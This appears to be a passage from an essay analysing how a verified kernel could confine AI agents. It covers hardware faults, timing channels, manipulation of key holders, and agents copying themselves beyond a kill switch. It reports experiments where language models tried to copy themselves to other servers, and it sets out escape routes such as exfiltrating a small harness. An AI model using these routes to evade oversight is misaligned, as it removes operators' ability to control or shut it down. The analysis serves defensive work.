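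A correct attestation shows which software the machine loaded, but not what has happened in its memory since. A kernel with an undiscovered flaw still has the expected hash. Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its key secret. In 2018, researchers extracted the attestation keys of Intel's SGX, a system for running protected programs, which would have let an ordinary computer pass for a protected one.

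### Hardware that breaks the rules

seL4's proofs assume that memory keeps what the kernel writes to it. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues showed that some patterns of ordinary memory access can change bits in neighbouring memory, which the program has no permission to write. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. If one of those bits is part of a capability or a page table, a program could gain rights that the kernel never granted, and every line of the kernel would still be correct.

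Servers usually have error-correcting memory, which typically repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two, but can miss three or more. A stronger defence is to make the most important decisions, such as whether a signature is valid, on a separate computer that shares no memory with the agent. The separate computer doesn't protect the isolation on the agent's own machine, which an ordinary kernel still has to enforce.

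The processor could also be sabotaged during manufacture. Wheeler describes a 2016 University of Michigan chip built to show that one factory employee could add a hidden weakness as small as a single logic gate. Diverse double-compiling would work for hardware in principle, but it requires checking whether two copies are identical, which is trivial for files but very hard for chips. X-ray methods can now map a chip without destroying it, which may eventually help. For most operators, buying processors from different manufacturers is probably the only practical precaution.

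Programs can leak information through timing even when the hardware works perfectly. Two programs on one processor share caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. If one program fills a cache, the other's next memory accesses take longer, so the first can send information by filling the cache or leaving it alone. This violates no permissions, and seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover it.

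In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues, including members of the seL4 group, added defences against this to seL4. Their version gives each compartment its own share of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel's code. When the processor switches compartments, the kernel clears the smaller caches and other state that the compartments have to share. Clearing takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, so the delay would reveal something about that program. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before completing the switch. If clearing takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, for instance, every switch could take 60.

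These defences closed many of the channels the researchers measured, but some processors keep hidden state that software has no way to clear. Programs running at the same time on different cores also compete for the connection to main memory, and ordinary processors cannot strictly divide its capacity. An operator can avoid the problem by never running an agent on a machine that holds secrets, which costs more but requires no new theory.

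The kernel's own answers can leak information too. The Unfireable Safety Kernel takes the same time to compare a correct key as a wrong one, so an attacker can't use timing to work out the key piece by piece. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they haven't yet dealt with what an agent could learn from the pattern of approvals and refusals.

### Persuading the key holders

An agent that can't forge a signature could still persuade people to sign. Human attackers can do this too, and Malka and colleagues list manipulating a distribution's maintainers as one way to get an altered program into its seed. Key holders can also act under pressure. The developers of the Qubes operating system, whom Wheeler quotes, want protection against a colleague who adds a hidden weakness because of blackmail or a warrant.

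The rule of three out of five gives much less protection against persuasion than against theft. Let $p$ be the chance that a given argument convinces any one holder, and suppose for now that the holders decide independently. The chance that at least three agree is

$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If $p$ is 5 percent, $P$ is 0.12 percent, as before. If $p$ is 30 percent, $P$ is 16 percent. At 50 percent the two are equal, so five holders are no safer than one. If $p$ is 60 percent, $P$ is 68 percent, so the group is easier to convince than a single person. Real holders would also talk to one another and read the same documents, which makes their mistakes more alike.

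It helps to limit the information that reaches the holders. They can refuse to communicate with the agent and decide only from the source code, a short description in a fixed format and the results of their own builds. A mandatory delay of several days removes the benefit of faking an emergency, but it also delays real repairs. None of this fully works if an AI wrote the code, because the code's comments and structure can also mislead a reader.

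Honest mistakes are probably more common than manipulation. Users already approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests, and key holders who had to sign updates every day might develop the same habit. They would consider each update more carefully if updates were rare, which is another reason to leave things like the Infinity Machine's search strategies out of the kernel.

### Copies on other machines

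A kernel confines programs only on the machines where it runs. If a copy of the agent runs elsewhere, the kernel can't stop it, limit it or record what it does. For example, the kill switch in the Unfireable Safety Kernel has no effect on a copy that never contacts that kernel.

Dobrin and Chmiel cite experiments by Apollo Research in which language models tried to copy themselves to other servers when doing so would have served their goals. The tests gave the models this opportunity, so the results are evidence of what models may attempt, not of whether they could get past a well-configured kernel. A person can also copy a model by stealing its weights or installing it on a computer without the usual restrictions.

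A kernel can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting outgoing data. If the weights take up one terabyte and the kernel allows 5 gigabytes a day at an even rate, sending them all would take 200 days, which gives people time to notice. But a one-megabyte harness, containing the agent's code, notes and tools, would be out in about 17 seconds. It could then use any other model for which it had credentials, or one whose weights anyone can download. The limit therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the harness.

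A developer can extend the kernel's protection to every computer that is supposed to run the model by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to machines that pass attestation. This protection ends if someone extracts the decrypted weights from one of those machines, or if the developer publishes them.

Operators can still restrict a copy they don't control by revoking its credentials, because the services it uses check those on their own computers. This stops the copy from using the operators' accounts, but not accounts it has opened or stolen since it left.
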